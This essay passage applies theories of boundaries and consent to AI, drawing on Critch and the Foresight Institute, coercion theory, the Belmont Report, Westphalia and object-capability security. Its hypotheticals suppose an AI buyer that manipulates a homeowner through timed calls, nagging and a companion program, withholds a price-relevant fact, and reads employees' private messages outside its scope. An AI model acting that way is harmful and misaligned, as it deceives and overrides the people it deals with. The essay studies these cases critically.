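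Vaccination is a harder case because either choice may lead to a crossing. Injecting an adult who has agreed is like surgery, but injecting one who refuses is a violation. If he then catches the disease and breathes on Ana, a virus she would certainly have refused enters her body. An AI that only respects boundaries can leave both of them alone, since it then crosses nobody's boundary itself. An AI that defends boundaries has to decide which crossing to prevent, and the definition of a violation doesn't specify which one matters more.

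A reader of Duettmann's post suggested a different measure: whether an agent's behaviour makes it harder for others to predict their own future, and so to plan it. By this measure, the gate across Ana's lane would be a violation because it wrecks her plans, even though it doesn't touch her. Every inventor whose product surprises the market would also be committing a violation. But an AI that locked Ana in a room with meals at fixed hours would not, since she could then predict her days almost perfectly.

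### Threats and offers

A robber's victim decides to hand over his wallet, so the question is what the robber did to that decision. Kiener distinguishes physical coercion, which moves or confines a person's body, from volitional coercion, which usually works through a threat that makes one choice much less painful than the others. Most modern discussion of threats goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion".

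A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they agree. Both definitions need a baseline, a course of events against which better and worse are measured. Nozick used a statistical baseline, which is what would normally happen, and a moral baseline, which is what morality requires to happen. By either baseline, a robber who demands your money at gunpoint is making a threat, because people normally aren't shot for keeping their money and ought not to be.

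In an example from Nozick, a slave owner beats a slave every morning, regardless of what the slave does. One day the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed. Nozick's solution was to use whichever course of events the recipient prefers as the baseline. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

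The same two baselines can be applied to the proposals the warehouse AI might make to Ana.

| What the AI proposes | Against what normally happens | Against what she is owed |
|---|---|---|
| Sell, or I will wreck your roof | Threat | Threat |
| Sell, or I will gate the lane, where you have no right of way | Threat | A hard bargain |
| Sell me your garden, and I will unlock the gate I have wrongly kept shut for years | Offer | Threat |
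| Sell for 250,000 euros, or keep the house and lane as they are | Offer | Offer |

Under Nozick's rule the two middle proposals are both threats, because Ana prefers the course of events in which the lane is open. But the rule may count too many proposals as threats. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) explains Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they normally would be, but is only making them a poorer offer. A landowner who stops letting the neighbours use a short cut seems similar to the merchant.

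Other critics think some offers coerce too. Joel Feinberg's example is a millionaire who will pay for the treatment a poor woman's child needs to survive, but only if she sleeps with him. He didn't cause the illness, and she is free to leave things as they are. David Zimmerman sets a narrower condition, that the person making the offer must also be keeping the other from something better. An employer does this by offering a badly paid job while blocking the worker from finding any other. An AI would also meet the condition if it bought every other house in the district, so that Ana had nowhere nearby to go, and then offered her a low price.

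These cases reflect a disagreement about whether coercion is a moral notion. On moralised views, a proposal coerces only if it is illegitimate. This explains why "do your job or I will fire you" isn't coercion and "sleep with me or I will fire you" is. On non-moralised views, a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces just as a robber does, but is justified in doing so. Kiener notes that defenders of non-moralised views often admit that they need a further value judgement to explain when coercion makes consent invalid.

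Some theorists conclude that there is no single concept of coercion. A threat to break a window, for example, may be wrong without being serious enough to excuse a killing or cancel a contract. American law is inconsistent about how free a choice must be to have legal effect. According to *Consent & Causation*, rape law treats a choice made under threats, fraud or mental impairment as autonomous enough to count as consent, while the law of causation treats the same kind of choice as too constrained to make the person responsible for what follows.

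### Who has a right to the lane

Nozick's later political philosophy relies entirely on the moral baseline. Whether someone's action is voluntary depends on what limits their alternatives. The action is voluntary if nature limits them, and if other people do, it is involuntary only if those people had no right to act as they did. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that this is circular. Nozick explains justice as the absence of coercion and coercion as the violation of rights, so someone who doesn't already know who has which rights learns nothing from either definition.

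Cohen's example closely resembles Ana's lane. Victor has a right of way across Fred's land, and Fred puts up an unclimbable fence. William has no right of way across Giles's land but regularly crosses it because Giles lets him, until Giles puts up a similar fence for good reasons. On Nozick's definition, Fred forces Victor to take another route, but Giles doesn't force William. Cohen thought this was plainly false, since William can't get through either.

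*Libertarianism, Freedom and the Problem of Circularity* (Dominiak, 2018) uses the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's analysis of rights, in which having a liberty to do something means having no duty not to do it. Suppose Giles has a liberty to build a fence, and building it forces William to walk around it. William then spends that effort involuntarily, which libertarians count as a violation of his rights. Giles must therefore have had a duty not to build the fence, which contradicts his liberty to build it.

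The contradiction depends on the libertarian premise that forcing someone always violates their rights. Cohen can reject that premise, as does anyone who thinks the police officer rightly forces the gunman to drop his gun. Dominiak's argument therefore shows that a libertarian can't adopt Cohen's use of the word "force", not that Cohen contradicts himself.

Alan Wertheimer's extension of the story, which Dominiak quotes, is more useful. Suppose Fred and Giles each put a gate in the fence and sell a key to the man who used to walk through. Victor can reasonably demand his money back, since Fred sold him something he already had, but William can't. Both men had to pay in a sense, but nobody can tell whether either payment stands without knowing who was entitled to what.

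If a violation is an entry without valid consent, and consent is valid only if nobody obtained it by a violation, then the definition of a violation is circular and can't be used to find the boundary. Critch's formal definition partly avoids this problem because it locates bodies and minds by the flow of influence, without mentioning rights or consent. Someone can use it to identify a threat to Ana's body and conclude that what she signs under that threat doesn't bind her. But the lane isn't part of her body or mind, so the definition of a violation is still circular when applied to the lane.

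Olsaretti's *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998) criticises the rights-based definition of voluntary choice and argues that libertarian defences of an unrestricted market depend on it. Kiener describes her later account of coercion, on which a threat is coercive if it would leave a person unacceptably worse off by the standard of an objective list of needs. On this account, William is probably not coerced, because he only has a longer walk. Ana would be coerced if a gate kept her from food and medical care, whoever owned the lane. Because the baseline is her needs, we can judge whether she is coerced without first settling the property question. But the list of needs is itself at least a small theory of what is good for people.

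### Deception and manipulation

When Ana agreed to talk to the AI, she opened a channel for information. A lie abuses that opening as the hidden pin abuses the handshake, and Critch's norm about putting true and helpful beliefs into a mind that has opened itself covers lies well. Manipulation is harder to cover because much of it involves no falsehood. Philosophers have proposed several criteria for it.

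Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This would cover an AI that has worked out from Ana's voice that she is most agreeable when tired, and so always rings her at nine in the evening. It wouldn't cover an AI that rings her forty times a week to ask whether she has changed her mind, because she knows what it is doing and why. Most people would still call that manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty with peer pressure and guilt trips, which are hard for their targets to miss.

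Another is trickery. In a 1996 paper Robert Noggle described manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for such states. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. An AI that made Ana feel guilty about the jobs the warehouse would bring, as though she owed the town her house, would be manipulating her in this sense. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account and argues that it fails in the cases that matter most. One known gap is that nagging and emotional blackmail needn't involve any faulty belief or feeling. The account's defenders also disagree about whose standard counts. If manipulation means inducing what the influencer regards as a mistake, an AI that sincerely thought everyone ought to feel guilty about owning a garden could tell Ana so every day without manipulating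 her.

A third criterion is pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if his patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best but agrees in order to stay on good terms. This criterion covers nagging but misses cases without pressure, such as a salesman who uses charm to steer a customer's attention away from a flaw.

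*Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) accepts that the trickery and pressure accounts each fit only some of the clear cases. Several philosophers have joined the two with an "or", which covers most of the known techniques but doesn't explain what they have in common. This is a more serious problem for someone writing a rule for an AI than for a philosopher, because the AI may come up with methods of persuasion that nobody has listed.

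Widening the definition to include every influence that isn't rational argument would go too far. It would cover dressing up for a job interview and printing frightening pictures on cigarette packets as part of a health campaign. Some evidence also suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 per cent survive than if they hear that 10 per cent die, and even a surgeon who gives both figures must give one first.

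### Changes to what people want

If an AI can't get Ana to sell, it might try to change her preferences so that she wants to. Critch describes letting somebody else change your preferences as a profound kind of vulnerability, and as a way of opening a boundary. There are good rules for when beliefs should change, such as Bayes' theorem, which specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a person's confidence. He knows of no comparable rules for preferences. If people had such rules, they could ask AI systems to respect them.

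He still sees value in people influencing one another's preferences. People who want the same things get along more easily, and he thinks society is held together in large part by beliefs and moral judgements that spread between people without careful reasoning. He compares this to an embryo, whose cells open channels to their neighbours and together build a body that no single cell could plan. He hopes that the pattern in which these channels open and close might show when people should let others shape their values. He also sees a parallel with corrigibility, since a corrigible AI opens its own mental boundary so that people can correct it.

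The comparison with embryos is limited because Ana and the warehouse AI do not survive or die together. An embryo's cells do, and they also share nearly all of their genes, so one cell's influence is unlikely to harm another.

The test of endogenous opening is also hard to apply to gradual change. Suppose the AI gives Ana a free companion program that she enjoys. Over two years, its conversations make her more interested in travel and less attached to her garden, and she then gladly sells the house. She opened the channel herself every evening, but by the time of the sale, the program has shaped the person whose consent we would ask for. Asking Ana beforehand whether she would accept such a change might help, but this requirement would rule out a good deal of education, since many teenagers would refuse to become adults who like opera. A narrower rule would require the AI to say what the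 program is for. If Ana would have deleted it on learning that its purpose was to get her house, then she did not open the channel to that influence.

Critch also counts some changes to the outside world as violations of a person's mind. People choose their actions using a simplified picture of how the world works. If an AI changes the world in a way that makes this picture useless, they can no longer choose actions for the effects they want.

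### The Belmont Report

Critch suggests that the Belmont Report of 1979 is a good model of how to tell a powerful, non-human institution to respect people. He regards science as a kind of superhuman intelligence, and in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* he praises the report for codifying how science should treat its human subjects. A US national commission wrote the report after a series of abuses, including the Tuskegee study, in which researchers observed the course of untreated syphilis in poor Black men and kept withholding effective treatment long after it became generally available.

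*Read the Belmont Report*, the US health department's online edition, divides respect for persons into two duties. Researchers must acknowledge the autonomy of people who can decide for themselves, and they must protect people who can't or who can do so only in part. For people who can decide, valid consent requires information, comprehension and voluntariness.

In considering how much researchers should tell volunteers, the commission rejected the standard of telling people whatever practitioners usually tell them, because research happens where there is no usual practice. It also doubted the standard of what a reasonable patient would want to know, because a volunteer takes on risks that aren't necessary for his own care and may want to know much more. It therefore suggested the standard of a "reasonable volunteer". Researchers may withhold some features of a study only if the study would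 otherwise fail, any undisclosed risks are minimal, and there is an adequate plan for telling the participants afterwards. They must never withhold information about risks to win somebody's cooperation.

Researchers are responsible for making sure the listener understands. They have to adapt the explanation to the listener and check whether it worked, with a test if necessary. The duty grows with the seriousness of the risk. Reciting the facts quickly and leaving no time for questions doesn't meet this duty.

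Voluntariness excludes coercion, which the commission defines as an overt threat of harm, and undue influence, which includes excessive or improper rewards. The commission admits that nobody can say precisely where legitimate persuasion ends. In its example of prisoners, respect seems to support both letting them volunteer and refusing them, because refusal takes away a choice, but prison may subtly push them into choices they wouldn't make outside.

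The Belmont Report's passages on people who can't consent are its most useful ones for a theory of boundaries, because it treats these people as still having a boundary. It asks researchers to consider infants, mentally disabled patients, the terminally ill and the comatose each on their own terms, and to let them choose as far as they are able. Researchers should honour their objections unless the study provides a therapy they can't get elsewhere. Researchers also need permission from a third party who is likely to understand the person's situation and act in their best interest, and who can watch the research and withdraw the person from it. Since people grow up, recover and decline, researchers should periodically review the judgement that someone lacks autonomy.

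An AI could follow most of this without sharing human values, because it mostly consists of procedures: disclose, check, wait for an answer, and stop when told to. The exception is when a third party decides for someone who can't. Nobody can act in the best interest of a comatose patient without some idea of what is good for people, so this part of the minimal target requires some shared values. An AI could leave the choice to a human relative, which is roughly what the commission asked of scientists, but that is harder if the relative relies on the AI to explain the choice.

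The commission didn't think consent was enough, even for competent adults. It added duties to do good, avoid harm, and distribute the burdens of research fairly. It also assumed that a review committee outside the laboratory would examine the risks before anyone asked a volunteer to accept them.

### An offer from a far cleverer buyer

Ana may face a buyer that understands her much better than any researcher understands a volunteer. The person questioning Dalrymple in their dialogue said that if you could simulate someone's brain from a detailed scan, that person would no longer be sovereign from your point of view, and the idea of a boundary would stop working. Dalrymple suggested using boundaries to identify the humans in the AI's model of the world and then treating them as players in a cooperative game, even if the AI understands them so well that it would otherwise see them as background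 characters. In a purchase, this would mean treating Ana's answer as hers to give even when the AI could predict it.

Prediction alone doesn't make a customer's choice less free. A friend who knows that she always orders the soup hasn't forced her to order it. Prediction becomes a problem when an AI uses it to choose a sales approach that will get her to buy whether or not the purchase is good for her.

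In the Foresight Institute's account, consent is valuable as evidence that both sides expect to gain. Suppose that half of the offers people like Ana receive would be good for them. With ordinary buyers, they accept 80 per cent of the good offers and 10 per cent of the bad ones, so the probability that an accepted offer is good is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89 per cent. Now suppose that a much more persuasive buyer gets signatures on 95 per cent of the good offers and 90 per cent of the bad ones. The probability falls to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.9), or about 51 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent chance that any offer is good. The sellers still signed by their own decision processes, but their signatures now mainly reflect the buyer's skill and are almost no evidence that the sale is good for them.

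This suggests that Ana accepts an offer freely if refusing would leave her no worse off than before the AI approached her, and if she would have turned down a clearly worse deal. Her acceptance stops being free when the AI picks its timing, wording and omissions so that she would sign whether or not the deal is good for her. A person who bakes bread before showing their house also influences buyers this way a little, but buyers still reject most bad houses, so it matters much less.

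The proposal resembles a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Moti Gorin. In that view, manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Both have the weakness that someone must say which reasons count. For Ana, the natural choice is to use the standards she held before the AI began to influence them. Those standards may be mistaken, but an AI that replaced them with better ones in order to buy her house would still have done what the companion program did.

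An AI can also mislead by omission. Suppose Ana's plot is worth 200,000 euros today and will be worth 600,000 once the planned railway station becomes public knowledge. The AI offers 250,000 without mentioning the station, and Ana accepts, believing she has gained 50,000 when she has given up 350,000. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) examines a more benign case, in which a speaker who sincerely holds a justified view leaves out a true fact for fear that it would mislead the listener. The AI leaves out the station because knowing about it would lead Ana to the right conclusion.

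Letting buyers keep such knowledge to themselves has some justification. If they had to disclose everything they found out, few would pay for research. Between two people who each know some things the other doesn't, the advantage also tends to even out over many deals. It wouldn't even out between Ana and an AI that knows more than she does about nearly everything. The commission's ban on withholding information about risks in order to win cooperation fits this case better than the customs of the property market. Under such a rule, the AI would have to tell Ana about the station, or at least that it knows something important about the price, and in that case let her find an adviser who can match its knowledge.

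The AI would have to enforce most of this on itself, because Ana can see whether her roof is intact but not which of a thousand possible phone calls the AI rejected before choosing the one she received.

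## The boundary of an institution

When Ana sells her house, she both signs the contract and moves out, but when an institution makes a deal, a few people usually sign and many others live with the result. Suppose the warehouse AI offers to buy the haulage firm where Ana works, which has 400 employees. To respect the firm's boundary, the AI has to know what the firm is, and the firm can't simply be the people in it. If a fifth of the staff leave at random each year and newcomers take their places, only about 43 of today's 400 will still be there in ten years, but customers will still think of it as the same firm.

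### What stays when the people leave

The economist Ludwig Lachmann thought that people can coordinate their plans because institutions keep their surroundings steady. That raised the problem of how institutions themselves hold together through change. Liberty Matters' *Lachmann on Fundamental and Secondary Institutions* (2018) explains that he distinguished "frequently mutable" institutions from "almost immutable" ones, but describes his meaning as obscure. On one reading, haulage firms come and go while contract law stays.

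The Foresight Institute looks instead at how outsiders deal with an institution. Someone posting a parcel doesn't need to know about the post office's trucks and schedules, and the clerk doesn't need to know that the parcel is a birthday present. The staff and vehicles can change as long as the counter works the same way. This view explains why a firm survives turnover, but not who has the right to close the counter.

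Critch defines boundaries by information flow, for social groups and national borders as well as for cells. His definition lets the parts of a system change, so turnover alone is not a problem for it. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) argues that living things continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries, so no model with stable Markov blankets can capture what keeps them alive. Critch's definition partly allows for this, since it requires a system's own decisions to keep remaking the separation. A commenter on his second post applied a similar requirement to groups. If two groups are statistically separate only because they happen never to talk, the commenter would not count that as a boundary unless somebody maintains it.

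A bigger difficulty is that employees go home. If the firm's interior includes Ana's mind only during working hours, whatever she learned overnight enters the firm each morning without passing through reception. Suppose each of the 400 employees brings in one bit of news that settles some choice at work one time in ten. By the same calculation as for the leaky cell, that is about 0.007 bits each, or nearly 3 bits a day. If the interior includes her mind around the clock, the leak disappears, because her eyes and ears are part of the firm's boundary. But then the boundary goes home with her, and anyone who talks to her at dinner is dealing with the firm. The Foresight Institute also expects remote work to let people hold jobs in several organisations at once, which would put the same mind inside several firms.

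The law defines an institution's boundary more precisely. A company is a legal person that can own trucks, sign contracts and go to court regardless of who works there, and its articles specify who may sign for it. An AI can look this up, but the answer depends on the state that keeps the register. The state can deny legal personality to a banned church that its members have kept going for centuries, yet grant it in full to a company that exists only as a register entry.

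The members of the banned church mostly want to run their own affairs, so one might instead define an institution's boundary by the matters it may decide without asking outsiders. For states, *Rethinking the Sovereign State Model* describes this as exclusive authority within geographic borders, and notes that people generally trace it to the 1648 Peace of Westphalia.

### The Peace of Westphalia

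The Foresight Institute uses the Peace of Westphalia as a model. In its account, each side in the Thirty Years' War had tried to force its values on the other, and both had suffered enormously. They then agreed to let each nation settle religious practice within its own borders with little interference. Guarantor powers had to defend the arrangement, and anyone injured under it could call on them.

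Historians dispute much of the first half of this. According to Duck of Minerva's *The Myth of Westphalia*, the peace reduced the authority over religion that German princes had held since 1555 and strengthened the Holy Roman Empire above them. It also made France and Sweden its guarantors, whereas the Foresight account names Spain and France. History Today's *Treaties and Turning Points* likewise concludes that the treaties did not radically change the nature of sovereignty.

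The Library of Congress' *The Peace of Westphalia* (2017) explains that the princes could still choose their territory's religion and make subjects conform. However, Protestants in Catholic territories could keep practising their faith if they had done so in 1624. The LWL, a regional authority in Westphalia that documents the peace, concludes that this rule largely neutralized the princes' power.

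Even subjects without a claim from 1624 had some protection, according to the treaty text in German History in Documents and Images. They could worship privately at home, attend services nearby and send their children to schools of their own confession abroad. Guilds could not exclude them for their religion. If they emigrated, they could sell their property or leave relatives in charge of it. But some lords could apparently still expel them, since one clause covers subjects whose lord orders them to leave. The treaty covered only three confessions, and magistrates had to stop anyone from attacking it, even in private.

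This makes Westphalia a poor precedent for a border that nobody may look behind, but a better one for nested boundaries, because the prince had less authority over worship inside people's homes. The Foresight argument about guarantors still holds, since outside powers did have a right to step in.

### Who consents for the group

Suppose the haulage firm's board accepts the AI's offer by four votes to one, and the staff then reject it in a ballot by 300 to 100. The firm's articles give the decision to the board. The AI has not violated the firm's boundary under the definition of a violation, because the firm accepted the offer through its own decision process.

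Suppose also that the sale gains the owners 8 million euros and that the AI plans to cut pay, costing each employee 15,000 euros, or 6 million in total. On the Foresight diagram, the deal is Pareto-preferred if the firm counts as one player, but not if each employee has an axis. According to Foresight, the full diagram would need an axis for everyone alive, and any one deal involves only some of them. Foresight doesn't explain how to tell whether a dispatcher is a party to the sale of her firm.

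The owners would gain 8 million euros, so they could pay each of the 400 employees 15,000 euros, 6 million in total, and still keep 2 million. If the staff have no say, the owners have no reason to pay them. If every employee has a veto, the last one to agree can demand most of the remaining 2 million. Requiring approval from both the board and a majority of the staff avoids both problems, but 201 employees could then accept a good payment for themselves and let the AI close the depot where the other 199 work.

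The Westphalian negotiators faced a version of this in the Diet, the Empire's assembly. They agreed that in matters where its members "cannot be considered as one body", the Catholic and Protestant sides would have to reach a friendly agreement, and a majority would not bind the minority. For the haulage firm, a similar rule might let the board alone sell trucks but require the staff's agreement on pay. This would sometimes produce deadlock, and somebody would have to decide when the firm counts as one body. The negotiators couldn't settle whether majorities should decide taxes, and left that to the next Diet.

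Employees can also leave, and the Foresight account relies heavily on this. But leaving protects them only against losses larger than the cost of changing jobs. If changing jobs would cost a driver 20,000 euros, she will stay and lose the 15,000. The AI might promise before the sale to leave pay alone, but the Foresight account also points out that a corporation has almost no formal way to bind itself, since its managers can change their minds. After the sale, the AI would control the managers. A contract with a union would protect employees much better than such a promise.

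A very persuasive buyer also has only a few people to win over on a board. Suppose each of five directors would independently accept a bad offer from an ordinary buyer one time in ten. The chance that at least three accept is then under 1 per cent, so the board is a much better judge than any one director. If a persuasive AI raises each director's chance of accepting to nine in ten, the chance of a majority accepting rises to over 99 per cent. The vote is then worse than one director's judgment, because each director is usually wrong. A ballot of all 400 employees would have the same weakness if the AI could persuade each employee as well as it can persuade a director.

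Some decisions are outside the board's authority. The board can sell the firm's buildings, but it can't consent to the AI reading Ana's medical records, which she has not handed over to the firm. The AI needs Ana's consent to read them, however the board votes.

### When one boundary lies inside another

The opposite conflict arises when a person inside an institution consents to an action that the institution forbids. Suppose a state has imprisoned a journalist for criticising its president, and she would welcome an AI's help.

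If respect for boundaries is only a side constraint, a limit on what the AI itself may do, the AI can usually avoid choosing between the prisoner's boundary and the state's. It can stay out of the country and also refuse to operate the prison's doors, since turning down a job crosses nobody's boundary, but the prisoner stays in her cell. An AI that defends boundaries has to choose. Even an AI that only respects them may have to choose if it runs a message service, because the prisoner would welcome a letter from her sister but the state's censors forbid it.

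One possible rule is to put the individual first, so the AI delivers the letter. This fits the idea that states deserve protection because of the people in them. But a murderer who had a fair trial also wants to get out, and taxpayers would often rather keep their money. The rule therefore needs to specify when a state may override an individual, and people disagree about that. The rule is also dangerous to give to an AI that defends boundaries, because almost every state wrongs someone, so the AI would have a reason to intervene in nearly all of them.

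Another rule gives each decision to the smallest unit able to make it. The Foresight Institute endorses a version of this, the subsidiarity principle, on which people should make joint decisions at the smallest scale necessary. The journalist can decide alone what to read, so the AI delivers the letter. Whether a murderer goes free affects many others, so a larger unit decides. The rule handles both cases well, but the censors will say that the journalist's letters affect national security. The institute admires villages in the Swiss Valais, where everyone may draw on a shared stream in return for a few days' maintenance a year, though it notes that these villages are small and that the mountains limit who gets in. But small units can also be harsh, and a family in dispute with such a village may have more to fear from its neighbours than from the distant state.

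The remaining option is to weigh each case without a general rule. This avoids applying a bad rule to an unforeseen case, but neither states nor prisoners could predict what the AI would do, so boundaries would no longer work as a Schelling point. The weighing would also draw on views about crime, speech and harm, which are the shared values the proposal was meant to avoid. The AI could leave the judgement to the courts, but the courts in the journalist's country imprisoned her.

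Subsidiarity seems to have the fewest drawbacks of the three for an AI that only respects boundaries, because the AI has to apply it only to its own actions, such as carrying a letter. If the AI also enforces boundaries on others, every dispute about which unit is able to decide becomes a dispute about where the AI may use force.

### Jobs and the scope of work

Institutions also have internal boundaries between one person's work and another's. Critch discusses these in the second part of his sequence, which is about effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good. He defines a job as a range of affairs that others hold someone responsible for observing and handling. He credits the movement with widening people's sense of their job to include problems such as poverty in distant countries. But he thinks the same habit of breaking down boundaries also weakened the boundary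 between work and private life, so that some people burned out.

Critch also applies the idea to whole organisations. Some people worried about AI hope for a "pivotal act", in which one organisation acts alone to make the world safer. Critch objects that this would violate many boundaries, and prefers a process that involves many institutions and gives none of them full control. He suspects that AI companies resist calls to make the whole world safe partly because the task looks like trespassing. A commenter offered the simpler explanation that taking the risks seriously would ruin the companies' business. As evidence, Critch says he has found it easier to persuade people to join a shared process, which fits his explanation but doesn't rule out the commenter's.

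Another commenter would define the limits of someone's role by their contracts and property. The two definitions can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the haulage firm's bookkeeper notices from the fuel receipts that drivers are skipping their legal rest breaks. Her contract covers only the accounts, but people may expect an accountant who sees this to speak up. Professions often have such duties, which neither the employer nor the employee chose.

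In a later part, Critch proposes "scoped consequentialism", in which an AI system works within a scope as an electrician does. The agent has a goal and a scope, and the scope limits what the agent thinks about as well as what it does. Suppose the haulage firm uses an AI to plan routes. It might make deliveries more punctual by reading drivers' private messages to find out who is about to resign, but the messages are outside its scope, so it shouldn't look. Critch warns against making the scope part of the goal. One reason is that an AI penalized for leaving its scope would still leave it whenever the gain exceeded the penalty. If reading the messages loses the AI 5 points and the punctuality gains it 6, it will read them.

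### Arbitrary and unjust boundaries

Critch's first post drew the objection that some boundaries are arbitrary or unjust, and that people should override them. The complaint that a boundary is arbitrary needs a different answer from the complaint that it is unjust.

Arbitrariness alone is a weak reason to override a boundary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether boundaries reflect the structure of the world or only "our collective practices and conventions". A straight border through a desert is a convention, but it can keep two armies apart. The Westphalian date was also arbitrary, but everyone could check it. A Protestant congregation could get back a church it lost in 1625 but generally not one it lost in 1623, a difference that justice doesn't explain.

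When a boundary is unjust, the Foresight Institute recommends competing with the bad institution instead of tearing it down. Its example is American universities, which the Thiel Fellowship challenges by paying talented students to start companies instead of attending. If a reformer has misunderstood what the old institution was good for, the new one fails and little is lost. This approach works when people are free to switch, but it doesn't help those who are prevented from leaving.

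A defender of boundaries should admit that overriding one is sometimes right, as when people crossed estate boundaries to free slaves. Whether an AI should do this on its own judgement is an open question. An AI told to override unjust boundaries needs a theory of justice, and if its theory is wrong, it will override boundaries it should respect. A narrower rule would be that no institution's boundary gives it rights over a person's body. This would prohibit slavery without requiring a full theory of justice, but it would also prohibit every prison, so it needs exceptions.

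Measuring information flow gives only limited help in telling a just border from an unjust one. A walled monastery, a ghetto whose wall outsiders guard, and a state that walls its own citizens in may all let equally little information through. Critch's requirement that a system's decisions maintain its boundary excludes the ghetto, because the people inside don't maintain the wall, but it doesn't exclude the state, which maintains its own border. Measuring information flow across each citizen's own boundary doesn't help either, because a guard who turns a citizen back at the gate adds no more infiltration than the gate across Ana's lane did.

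The measure also doesn't capture how a border came about. If a state conquers a province in one year and seals the new border for the next 99, the average infiltration over the century barely reflects the conquest, while the maximum is the same for every country that an army has ever entered. Critch claims only that different observers can agree on where a boundary is, and his theory may achieve that for many borders, but whether a border is just depends on history and on what people owe one another.

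### Institutions with no people inside

After the sale, the AI might replace the board, the dispatchers and the drivers with software. The firm would legally be the same company. By Critch's measure, its boundary might be sharper than before, since no employees would come and go and all its messages could pass through known channels. It would also make decisions that keep it going. By these two tests, the firm without people deserves at least as much protection as the one that employed Ana.

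If AI systems replace all of a firm's staff, the people with a stake in the firm are outside it. They may include shareholders, former drivers who draw pensions, and customers whose addresses it holds. If someone breaks into the firm's computers, these people suffer, which is a good reason to leave the firm alone. A government ministry staffed by AI systems is different, because citizens are still members of the state even if no official is human. If AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, those would be a reason to protect the systems themselves, as a driver's interests are a reason to protect the driver.

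Suppose the AI sets up a company that owns itself, employs nobody and owes nothing to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* describes collective acceptance theories, which it associates with John Searle. On these theories, such a company exists because people accept it as one. If people stopped accepting it, it is hard to see whom they would have wronged. They might still leave it alone to avoid weakening a rule that protects other companies.

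Protecting empty institutions for their own sake would also be easy to abuse. An AI that had to let inspectors into its warehouse could divide the warehouse among a thousand companies, each with a right to refuse entry. If a new road needed the consent of every landowner on the route, the AI could block it by registering a company and having it buy one plot. Requiring each institution to identify the people it protects would make this harder, although the AI could meet the requirement by hiring one person for each company.

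## The boundary of a software system

If software replaced everyone at the haulage firm, the firm's boundary would depend on which messages its programs accept and how they respond. Programmers were working on that question long before anyone proposed boundaries as a target for AI, and they can answer it exactly for one kind of program.

*Uphold Voluntarism*, a chapter of the Foresight book, explains why boundaries are easier to enforce for software than for houses. A strong enough force will break any wall, but perfect digital boundaries are "cheap and plentiful". For example, an ordinary processor keeps each running program inside its own area of memory. The chapter warns that digital security is still extraordinarily hard, though in a different way from physical security.

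### One parcel and no house key

In programming, an object bundles data with the code that works on it. In an object-capability system, code outside the object can't read or change the data directly. It can only send the object a message, and the object's code determines what happens next. Sending a message requires a reference to the object, which both names the object and gives the right to use it. Programs can't forge references, so knowing that an object exists is not enough to use it. A program gets a reference by creating the object, by starting out with a reference, or by receiving one from another program that has one.

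Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Gaming the Future*, gave a full account of the approach in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006). He describes how people combine separately written programs so that they will cooperate, but the programs may damage one another instead. He wanted to allow the intended cooperation while keeping that danger small.

For example, a program on Ana's computer, the client, might hold references to two objects, a parcel for her father and the lock on her front door. The client sends a courier's delivery object the message "deliver", along with the reference to the parcel and her father's address. The delivery object can now move the parcel. It can't open the door, even without a rule against doing so, because nobody gave it a reference to the lock and it can't make one.

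The parcel's contents are safe too if its code replies only to requests for its weight and destination, which is called encapsulation. The delivery object may also pass its reference to the parcel on to a driver object without going back to the client, which is called delegation. The driver object then has access to Ana's parcel but to none of the other parcels that the courier is carrying.

The client has followed the principle of least authority, which is to give a party only the powers its task needs. In *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches*, Duettmann points out that letting a courier into the house risks general theft, while handing over one parcel risks only that parcel. Least authority can't remove the remaining risk, because a courier who can deliver a parcel can also drop it.

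Ana may want to change her mind after the parcel has left. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro object to earlier proofs that capability systems can't take back a right once someone has it, because the proofs are based only on which objects hold references to which others and ignore what the objects' code does. The client can create an object that forwards messages to the parcel until the client switches it off, and give the courier a reference only to this forwarder. Ana can then withdraw her consent, although the courier keeps anything it learned in the meantime.

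Some hardware now enforces the same idea. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, describes a processor design called CHERI in which each reference contains a memory address and the range of memory it gives access to. A hidden one-bit tag marks the reference as genuine, and the hardware clears the tag if ordinary code writes over the reference. Code can narrow the range but never widen it. So if Ana's customer record occupies 4,000 bytes and her postal address takes up 100 of them, the client can give the courier a reference to those 100, and the courier cannot extend it to the rest.

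### The confused deputy

A reference shows that a program can act, but not on whose behalf. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about this from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer gave the name of the billing file as the file for debugging notes. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

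The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the system checked only the compiler's rights. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and could not specify which one it was using.

Hardy's team couldn't solve this by making the compiler check file names, because the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one and some customers had good reasons to write to that directory. They then added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy's last written version of the conditions for opening a file contained fourteen logical "and"s and "or"s.

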